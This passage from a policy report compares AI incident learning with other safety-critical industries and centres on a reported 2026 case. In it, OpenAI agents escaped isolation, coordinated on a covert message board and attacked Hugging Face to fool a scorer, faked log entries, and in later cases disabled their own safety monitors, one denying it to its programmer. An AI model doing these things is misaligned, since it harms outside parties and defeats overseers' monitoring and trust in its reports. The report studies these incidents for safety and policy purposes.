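| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during an ExploitGym run | Staff on call investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed cyber evaluations |
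| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In June, responders had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the board or why it mattered, much as the lesson of Davis-Besse didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

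Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their task. The attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

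### Why the agents attacked

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents seemed to have been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report still says they wanted to find solutions online.

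METR's account of the motive is more convincing because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw working. The investigation still had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that matters to its conclusions. METR couldn't run the main model involved. It also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

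About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which looked like small tests of a way to fool the scorer. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed larger fakes, so it couldn't trust the transcripts the way crash investigators can usually trust a flight recorder.

The scoring may have encouraged cheating. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors examined how the test was marked. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, a cheat gets through with probability $p$, and the scorer deducts $c$ for each cheat it catches. An agent that can't solve the task and cheats will then score on average

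$$p-(1-p)c$$

With no penalty, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest failure whenever a cheat has any chance of working. It has a lower one only if the penalty $c$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a cheat works. That threshold is about 0.05 if 1 cheat in 20 gets through, 1 if half do, and 9 if nine in ten do. A small penalty is enough only if the scorer already catches nearly every cheat, and any penalty for getting caught also encourages better concealment.

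The agents had learned to cheat in training, not from the July scores, since an evaluation doesn't change the model. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training runs and found that cheating had increased over them. In one run, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had also become more frequent.

### What had been predicted, and whether it helped

Amodei and colleagues had predicted the general failure ten years earlier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had also anticipated cooperation between agents, listing collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of AI systems could fail. So, as with the Reactor Safety Study, researchers had covered the broad categories of failure.

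The details are harder to find in earlier warnings. The agents were working on separate tasks and came across each other through a shared software service. Some then ran experiments to gather information for the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of success. This differs from the usual picture of reward hacking, in which a system pursues its own score. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate from training with an approved teamwork tool, where helping other agents is rewarded.

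*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tests how cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

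These experiments came after the incident, so they couldn't have influenced the safeguards in place in July, though earlier work had influenced some of them. OpenAI isolated its agents, fixed the reward hacks it found, and monitored the chain of thought of its internal coding agents. The versions it sold to customers had further protection, including written instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviewed risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software from the customer versions reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%, and the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

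But OpenAI had not applied most of this protection to its research, where its most persistent model was running with fewer restrictions. OpenAI had to switch off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability to attack, but it could still have monitored their reasoning. The agents were isolated in separate containers, but they all depended on one shared service, a weakness like that of the two basement pumps.

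After the incident, OpenAI stopped all work with the main model, removed the shared service from the agents' environment and began extending its monitoring to training and evaluation. It is also adding trip wires, a remedy that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. The prediction had led to safeguards for customers, but OpenAI began extending them to its own research only after the accident.

### How long disclosure took

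Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. It didn't yet know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The public explanation came eight days after the attack ended, which is fast compared with most of the nuclear and aviation cases, though Hugging Face's announcement had made it hard for OpenAI to delay.

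The earlier warning signs took much longer to become public. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but OpenAI first described this at a security conference in August. If it had shared this in May, other companies could have checked their own systems about six weeks before the attack.

OpenAI disclosed the next incidents sooner, although they apparently had no outside victim. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two events during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent told not to send messages on the company's chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI published its account on 20 October, 17 and 14 days after the events.

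### Do contrived tests overstate the danger?

Critics often object that researchers set up tests to produce bad behaviour and then announce that they have found it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related criticism. It compares research on deceptive AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used weak controls and read human intentions into animals.

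The objection partly applies to the evidence here. Vaid's agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a person might reasonably take that as permission to do the minimum. The July agents had been told to hack, some were given impossible tasks, and they lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that depended on a rare combination of events.

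However, the company didn't intend to provoke an attack or give agents impossible tasks, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. AI companies run agents in training and evaluation every day, so those settings are also a form of real use. The October incidents show agents weakening safeguards outside a test, during ordinary coding work. They may not be reward hacking, since it isn't clear what score the agents could have gained, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

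Even a much lower rate of attacks may still be a problem in a widely used product. Suppose 1 agent in 20 would attack outside systems in a bare evaluation, and the finished product's safeguards made this 100 times rarer. A million similar tasks would still lead to 500 attacks. The real number is probably far lower, because customers rarely ask for anything like ExploitGym. Like the bench test in which the pump failed in gritty water, the evaluation shows a way the agent can fail but not how often customers will meet the same conditions.

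### Precursors, but of what?

Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to stop or correct AI systems. In July, OpenAI shut down the main model within days of learning about the attack. It is unclear whether the incident is a precursor of something worse.

The July agents escaped from isolation, organised without permission and tampered with their own records. These actions could all contribute to a much larger disaster, but other elements of one were missing. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for faking records was to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents' goal was a passing mark, which gave them no obvious reason to hold on to power after the test. A sceptic can therefore accept every fact about the incident and still call it an ordinary, if alarming,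 security failure.

Experts disagree about the larger danger. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His company was the victim of this incident, so he has no obvious reason to play it down, but the company also depends on the free exchange of AI models, which stricter rules could limit. Mazeika told IT Brew that recent incidents had made his work feel more urgent. He described the problem of models evading their monitors as "mainly theoretical until recently". His employer had campaigned on extinction risk well before these incidents.

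Nuclear regulators can calculate how close a near miss came to melting a core because they have a model of the plant. Nobody has an accepted model of how a loss of control over AI would unfold, and counting incidents can't replace one. Financiarul's article, again relying on Fortune, reports over 100 incidents in which agents from leading companies escaped and attacked outside organisations. If none of 100 led to a catastrophe, the bound used for aircraft failures rules out only a chance above about 3% per incident. The record is consistent with a true chance of zero or of 1 in 50. The 3% limit applies to future agents only if they resemble those of 2026, which is doubtful when their abilities are changing so quickly.

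Companies can record incidents without settling this question. In October 2026, US agencies proposed a definition of a control incident that covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The definition doesn't require harm, so it would have covered the events of May and June. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. Like the caretaker with the three basement pumps, analysts could then check whether escapes, unauthorised cooperation and faked records occur together more often than they would by chance.

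## AI research, company policies and laws: how attention is divided

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the research literature and found that most of it dealt with practical problems in existing systems, whereas critics often assume that most of the field is about human extinction. Company policies and laws, unlike the research, concentrate on disasters that haven't happened, and have only recently begun to require reports of actual incidents.

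### What 383 papers were about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of published research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished this search on 1 November 2023 with 2,666 papers, and found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

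| Risk | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled data make a system's classifications unreliable | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a system reached its decision | 72 |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system needs to do | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning | 54 |
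| Adversarial attack | Someone alters an input to fool the system | 49 |
| Changing conditions | The system meets data unlike those it learned from | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system resists correction or tampers with its own reward | 20 |

The counts add up to 475, more than the 383 papers, because some papers address several risks. The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last group, which contains about 5% of the papers.

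The result depends heavily on the definition of safety. Searching for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine-learning research that many people wouldn't call AI safety. Suppose a stricter reader leaves out noise, adversarial attacks and changing conditions, which removes 206 of the 475 entries. The two groups closest to worries about losing control of AI, lack of control enforcement and undesirable behaviour, then rise from

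$$\frac{57+20}{475} \approx 16\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{57+20}{269} \approx 29\%$$

The review also leaves out most preprints and all discussion on online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. People who worry about existential risk do much of their writing there. The review is therefore good evidence that peer-reviewed AI safety research isn't mainly about extinction, but weaker evidence about what the best-known AI safety groups do. It is also old for this field. A brief search found no later count of this kind, and no breakdown of funding by topic.

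Most of the research on practical problems seems to concern failures that researchers produce in tests, rather than real accidents. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers in their review by method, 115 developed and tested algorithms, 86 simulated agents, 15 were purely philosophical, and only 7 tested systems in the real world. The review may undercount research on real accidents because it excluded papers specific to one application, which could include studies of self-driving car crashes.

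### Company frameworks and capability thresholds

The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to develop, without extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three main areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

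Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure a model's progress towards that harm. The harm must also be one that people couldn't cause in the same way without advanced AI. This last condition excludes most harms with a long record, so the framework deliberately focuses on hypothetical failures.

Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. The company decides whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by testing its abilities, without waiting for an accident or calculating the probability of one. One such test, meant to measure a hypothetical danger, led to an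 observed failure, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

A threshold is useful only if the company has thought of the right danger. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of searching for hazards. Experts in a workshop can find important dangers, but outsiders can't easily check what they missed.

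Companies can also weaken their frameworks. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine AI companies, warned that many developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments. Incidents can lead companies to strengthen their frameworks instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the break-in.

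### Borrowing hazard analysis from older industries

Mylius tried a more systematic search using STPA, the method that Leveson prefers to HAZOP. His example is an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read confidential code, and nobody knows whether the agent can be trusted.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as the theft of code, and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls each part of the system, including engineers, monitoring software and human auditors. For every command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each problem.

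The team responsible for ordering the agent's shutdown might never give the order after a leak, give it when nothing has leaked, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off for longer than necessary. OpenAI's staff let their own test continue after the alert in June 2026. Mylius didn't predict that incident, but asking how an order to stop the test might go wrong could have led OpenAI to decide beforehand who would give it and on what evidence.

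There is little evidence that STPA improves safety at AI companies. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of ordinary software. Mylius's own example is a single analysis of a hypothetical company, so it can't show how many real incidents the method would catch.

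*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method that Rasmussen's team used for reactors. Unlike reactors, modern AI models can't easily be divided into parts with known failure rates. They can also fail in ways the analyst did not include, as the July agents did when they turned a software service into a message board.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to start with a model's abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how these could lead to harm. The assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

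A hypothetical example shows the uses and limits of such estimates. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year and wants to know how often the agent might break into customer records. Three things have to happen for a break-in to occur.

| Step | Estimated chance | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't finish the task with the access it has | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | A rough guess by the staff who assign the tasks |
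| It then tries to get into the customer records | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Tests on artificial tasks |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Security experts' judgement |

If all three chances are at the bottom of their bands, the company should expect

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.01$$

break-ins a year, or one a century. If all three are at the top, it should expect ten a year. The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, since that would require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction, but the range is still too wide to settle whether the agent is safe enough.

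Now suppose the company checks its logs and finds that the agent lacked the access it needed in 1 task out of 30. The expected number of break-ins is then between one every 30 years and about three a year. This range is still wide, but ten times narrower than before. The company could narrow it further by recording every attempt to reach the customer records, including those the safeguards stopped. Writing down where each number came from shows the company which records it most needs to keep.

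### Incident databases without a denominator

Two public collections try to record incidents across all of AI. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether to add it. The database relies mainly on press coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news articles.

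Journalists are more likely to report an accident that hurts someone than a near miss inside a company. For example, the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May 2026 were not in the news until the company disclosed them. The databases therefore probably miss many of the precursors that would be most useful for preventing larger accidents.

Incident databases also can't show how often AI systems fail, because they don't record how much people use those systems. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, while use of AI triples. The number of recorded incidents per use has fallen by a third. If journalists also covered twice as large a share of incidents in the second year, the true rate has fallen by two thirds. A headline saying that recorded incidents had doubled would be accurate but misleading. If journalists lost interest and covered a smaller share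 of incidents, the database could instead miss a real increase.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts who advised the state's governor, proposed a "trust but verify" approach that would rely on companies to manage risks but let the government check their claims. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the state could set up a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

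### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for different kinds of AI. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In draft guidance on this article, the European Commission (2025) said it wanted to match the OECD's definitions where possible, which would make records easier to combine. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, so it is more relevant to companies like OpenAI. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

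Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code asks them to model how their AI could contribute to four kinds of disaster: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines, which vary with the harm, for the first report on a serious incident.

| Harm | Deadline |
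|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, companies must also consider serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks. If an incident undermines their case that a model is safe enough, they must update the assessment. The EPA has a similar rule for chemical plants, whose owners must use their accident history to choose scenarios.

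A company may fail to act on an incident report because nobody is responsible for doing so. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains this duty using practices from other safety-critical industries. Assigning these responsibilities might have helped news of the agents' message board reach OpenAI's leaders sooner.

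California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists topics the framework must cover but sets no other standard for its contents. According to a California Assembly analysis, companies need only describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies must review their frameworks every year, according to the Brookings Institution. The law firm O'Melveny reports that they must also send the state regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and that they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

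A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office may share reports with the governor, lawmakers and other agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but from 2027 the office will publish anonymous summaries. Other companies may therefore wait months to learn about an accident, and the summary may leave out details they need to prevent a similar one.

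SB 53 links incident records to risk analysis less closely than the European code does. Developers have to explain how they respond to incidents and what would trigger an update to their frameworks, but they choose the triggers themselves. An incident doesn't automatically require them to repeat a risk assessment.

California's SB 53 addresses both observed and hypothetical failures. It requires companies to report incidents and doesn't require approval before a release. But companies must also assess the risk of an AI disaster with more than 50 deaths, and no such disaster is on record. The Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours light regulation, is therefore only partly right when it praises the law in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for being based on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

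New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, reports that Illinois has also followed California's approach.

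### A break-in below the reporting threshold

California had earlier considered a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required AI companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and be able to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction, according to the news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

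Less than two years after the veto, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe that has actually happened, and certain thefts of models and losses of control, but only if they cause death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were taking part in a test.

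Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat the case as evidence that governments need better rules for sharing information. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53, including by extending it to models in training and evaluation.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong and that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The incident shows that models can escape isolation and attack outsiders, which is part of what he had warned about, but it doesn't confirm the predictions in his bill about mass deaths. His stronger argument is that outside audits, which could have begun before anything went wrong, might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test.

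There are reasonable arguments for a high reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Too many minor reports could also hide the important ones, as they can in other industries. But California could ask for brief, confidential reports of near misses and reserve full investigations for the worst. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and it can't do that well if it leaves out an incident this informative.

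Audits could also help the state check what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent auditors examine companies' internal systems as well as their products, and review them again after a serious incident. It says the most demanding audits it proposes, which could rule out serious deception by a company, aren't feasible yet.

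The METR investigation shows how the terms of access can limit what investigators examine. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Under similar terms, an investigator at Three Mile Island could have described the stuck valve but not the warnings that never reached the operators.

### What regulators had done by late 2026

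The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order companies to correct problems and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

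In some requests, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The requests come before any formal case, so they don't mean that the office has found a violation.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law required the company to report it, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI's home state did not require it to report the break-in.

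Enforcement in California has been less visible. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it had complied and that some wording in its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 mainly requires companies to keep their own promises, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less, and vague promises can make violations hard to prove.

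The attorney general, Rob Bonta, later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when SB 53 passed, no leading company's models had met the law's thresholds for an incident report.

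## What the industries have in common and where they differ

Reactor owners, aircraft makers, chemical companies and drug companies all have to analyse possible failures before they start and study what goes wrong afterwards. The table summarises American rules for reactors, airliners and chemical plants, and European rules for medicines. The failures come from several countries.

| Industry | What they must study before operation | What they learn from the record | What supports the analysis | How the analysis failed | How the learning failed |
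|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Accidents the plant must withstand, such as a large pipe break | Faults that plants must report, which the NRC checks for precursors | Physics, component failure rates, small test reactors | Regulators concentrated on large breaks, and a small leak led to the Three Mile Island accident | The warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators |
| Aviation | Each possible failure, its severity and how often it could happen | Accidents, service experience, and near misses that crews report voluntarily | Component data, long service of similar aircraft, simulators | Boeing misjudged how pilots would cope with MCAS | The FAA did not act on near misses around Washington |
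| Chemicals | Deviations from normal running, a worst-case release and a likelier one | Harmful releases of the past five years, and near misses that could have been catastrophic | Chemistry, models of how gas spreads, staff knowledge | Shell thought the reaction at Moerdijk was impossible | BP left most of the earlier releases at Texas City uninvestigated |
| Medicines | Effects in animals and trial patients, suspected harms, gaps in knowledge | Side effects in ordinary use | Animal studies, tests on human cells, clinical trials | Monkeys tolerated TGN1412, which nearly killed six men | Researchers had left a similar reaction unpublished |

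Someone could have imagined every danger that these analyses missed. Rasmussen's team had warned about small leaks, Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS, scientists had once tested the catalyst used at Moerdijk, and TeGenero knew that its drug activated T cells. The analysts misjudged how the failure would unfold or whether an old result still held. When people failed to learn from earlier failures, somebody already had the warning, but it didn't get through or the people who received it did nothing. These cases are all famous disasters that were investigated publicly, so we can't tell from them how often anticipating failures or learning from past ones succeeds.

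### How long an industry waits for a lesson

The industries differ greatly in the size of their records. If failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ per unit of use, and the whole industry logs $N$ units of use a year, the average wait for one failure is $1/(\lambda N)$ years. The numbers of reactors, flight hours and patients below are round, illustrative figures.

| Failure | Assumed rate | Use per year | Average wait |
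|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 400 reactors | 50 years |
| Airliner disaster caused by a system fault | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 15 million hours | 8 months |
| Chemical accident with effects outside the site | 1 in 360 plant-years | 12,000 plants | 11 days |
| Rare side effect of one drug | 1 in 10,000 patients a year | 1 million patients | 4 days |

At these rates, an engineer could spend a whole career in nuclear power without a core melting anywhere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues that most people who run complex systems will never go through a severe failure, so experience teaches them little about one. The nuclear industry therefore relies on precursors, which the NRC analyses centrally before sharing the results with all plants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster*. The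 airline industry, which has many more events to learn from, takes a decentralised approach.

A short wait doesn't guarantee quick learning. The drug has the shortest wait in the table, but patients also have heart attacks for other reasons, so a doctor usually can't tell which ones the drug caused. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, but near misses, like those around Washington, are easier to ignore.

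### How bad one accident can be

Waiting for a record of accidents makes sense only if people can bear the accidents. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, explains that they can't when an error may harm a very large number of people, do irreversible damage, or take decades to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

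The pig-organ case fits this explanation well. The FDA halted trials over a virus that had not infected any patients, because an infection might have spread to people outside the trials. TGN1412 could harm only the people who took it, and regulators let the trial go ahead based on animal studies.

Severity explains much less about how strict the rules are. The gas leak at Bhopal quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. The UCLA article puts Chernobyl's toll at about 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Yet the EPA rule sets no maximum probability for a release like the one at Bhopal, while the FAA sets one for any aircraft failure that would kill two people.

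Who gets hurt may be part of the explanation. The National Academy of Engineering notes that industries differ in how they spread harm among employees, customers and the public. People also seem to fear a single large accident more than the same number of scattered deaths. According to figures in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, air pollution from the normal operation of American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010, more than three times the projected death toll from Chernobyl.

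### Whether the design stays the same

A record is most useful when new machines resemble old ones. This idea is central to Downer's explanation of why airliners are so safe, and the UCLA article applies it to reactors too. On this account, an innovation changes the ways a system can fail, and people regain their understanding as they gain experience with a stable design.

The 737 MAX shows how a small design change can make a long record less useful as evidence of safety. Fifty years of flying the 737 provided no experience of software that pushed the nose down repeatedly. At Moerdijk, the plant stayed much the same while the catalyst changed, and the staff kept trusting tests of the old one. In both cases, the familiar part of the design probably made people less suspicious of the new part.

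Even when a design hasn't changed, people have to recognise that the record of past failures applies to it. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had reactors from the same supplier, but reviewers dismissed the earlier event at Davis-Besse because of a missing relay and a different make of valve.

A new product can do harm in a familiar way. This can be true even of new drugs, though each is a new substance that companies must test afresh. TGN1412 was new, but doctors already knew the kind of reaction it caused from an older antibody. Most of the reactive accidents that the Chemical Safety Board studied also involved known hazards. The UCLA article credits many successes in controlling pollution to the fact that even disruptive inventions release familiar chemicals that behave in familiar ways.

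### Whether anyone can stage the failure

In the 1970s many people feared that splicing genes from one organism into another would create new epidemics. Morone and Woodhouse describe how researchers could simulate the worst cases in a well-controlled laboratory. The results, together with years of safe experiments, persuaded regulators to relax the strict early rules.

Reactor engineers can stage only parts of the accident they fear. In the early 1950s they worried that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they let it boil in small experimental reactors. The reactors stayed under control, and the industry began designing boiling-water plants. Deliberately melting down a full-sized reactor would be much less useful, because a meltdown can follow many courses and even several tests would probably leave the main questions unanswered. It would also need a very remote site.

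Boeing had a much easier task because it could crash a simulator as many times as it needed to, but it never simulated the failed vane. Shell could have repeated the old test of its catalyst. TGN1412 was a harder case because the obvious test on human blood cells would have wrongly suggested that the drug was safe.

This factor seems to explain more than the others about how good the evidence for a hypothetical failure can be, but it doesn't explain whether anyone will gather that evidence. Two of the worst analyses in the table concerned failures that engineers could have staged safely and fairly cheaply.

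### Five sectors, two kinds of analysis

Engineers can ask whether a system would survive a specified event, however unlikely, or estimate how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys five sectors and concludes that all of them do both, using fixed requirements for events that society considers unacceptable and probabilities for the wider range of risks.

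| Sector | Fixed requirement | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Withstand a set list of severe accidents | How often a core would melt, whether radiation would escape, and whom it would harm |
| Civil aviation | Climb safely after an engine fails at the worst point of takeoff | A grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | A severity score for each known weakness | Simulations of yearly losses in dollars |
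| Finance | Stress tests against a severe recession or market fall | The loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5 days in 100 |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight | Used selectively, for new hazards |

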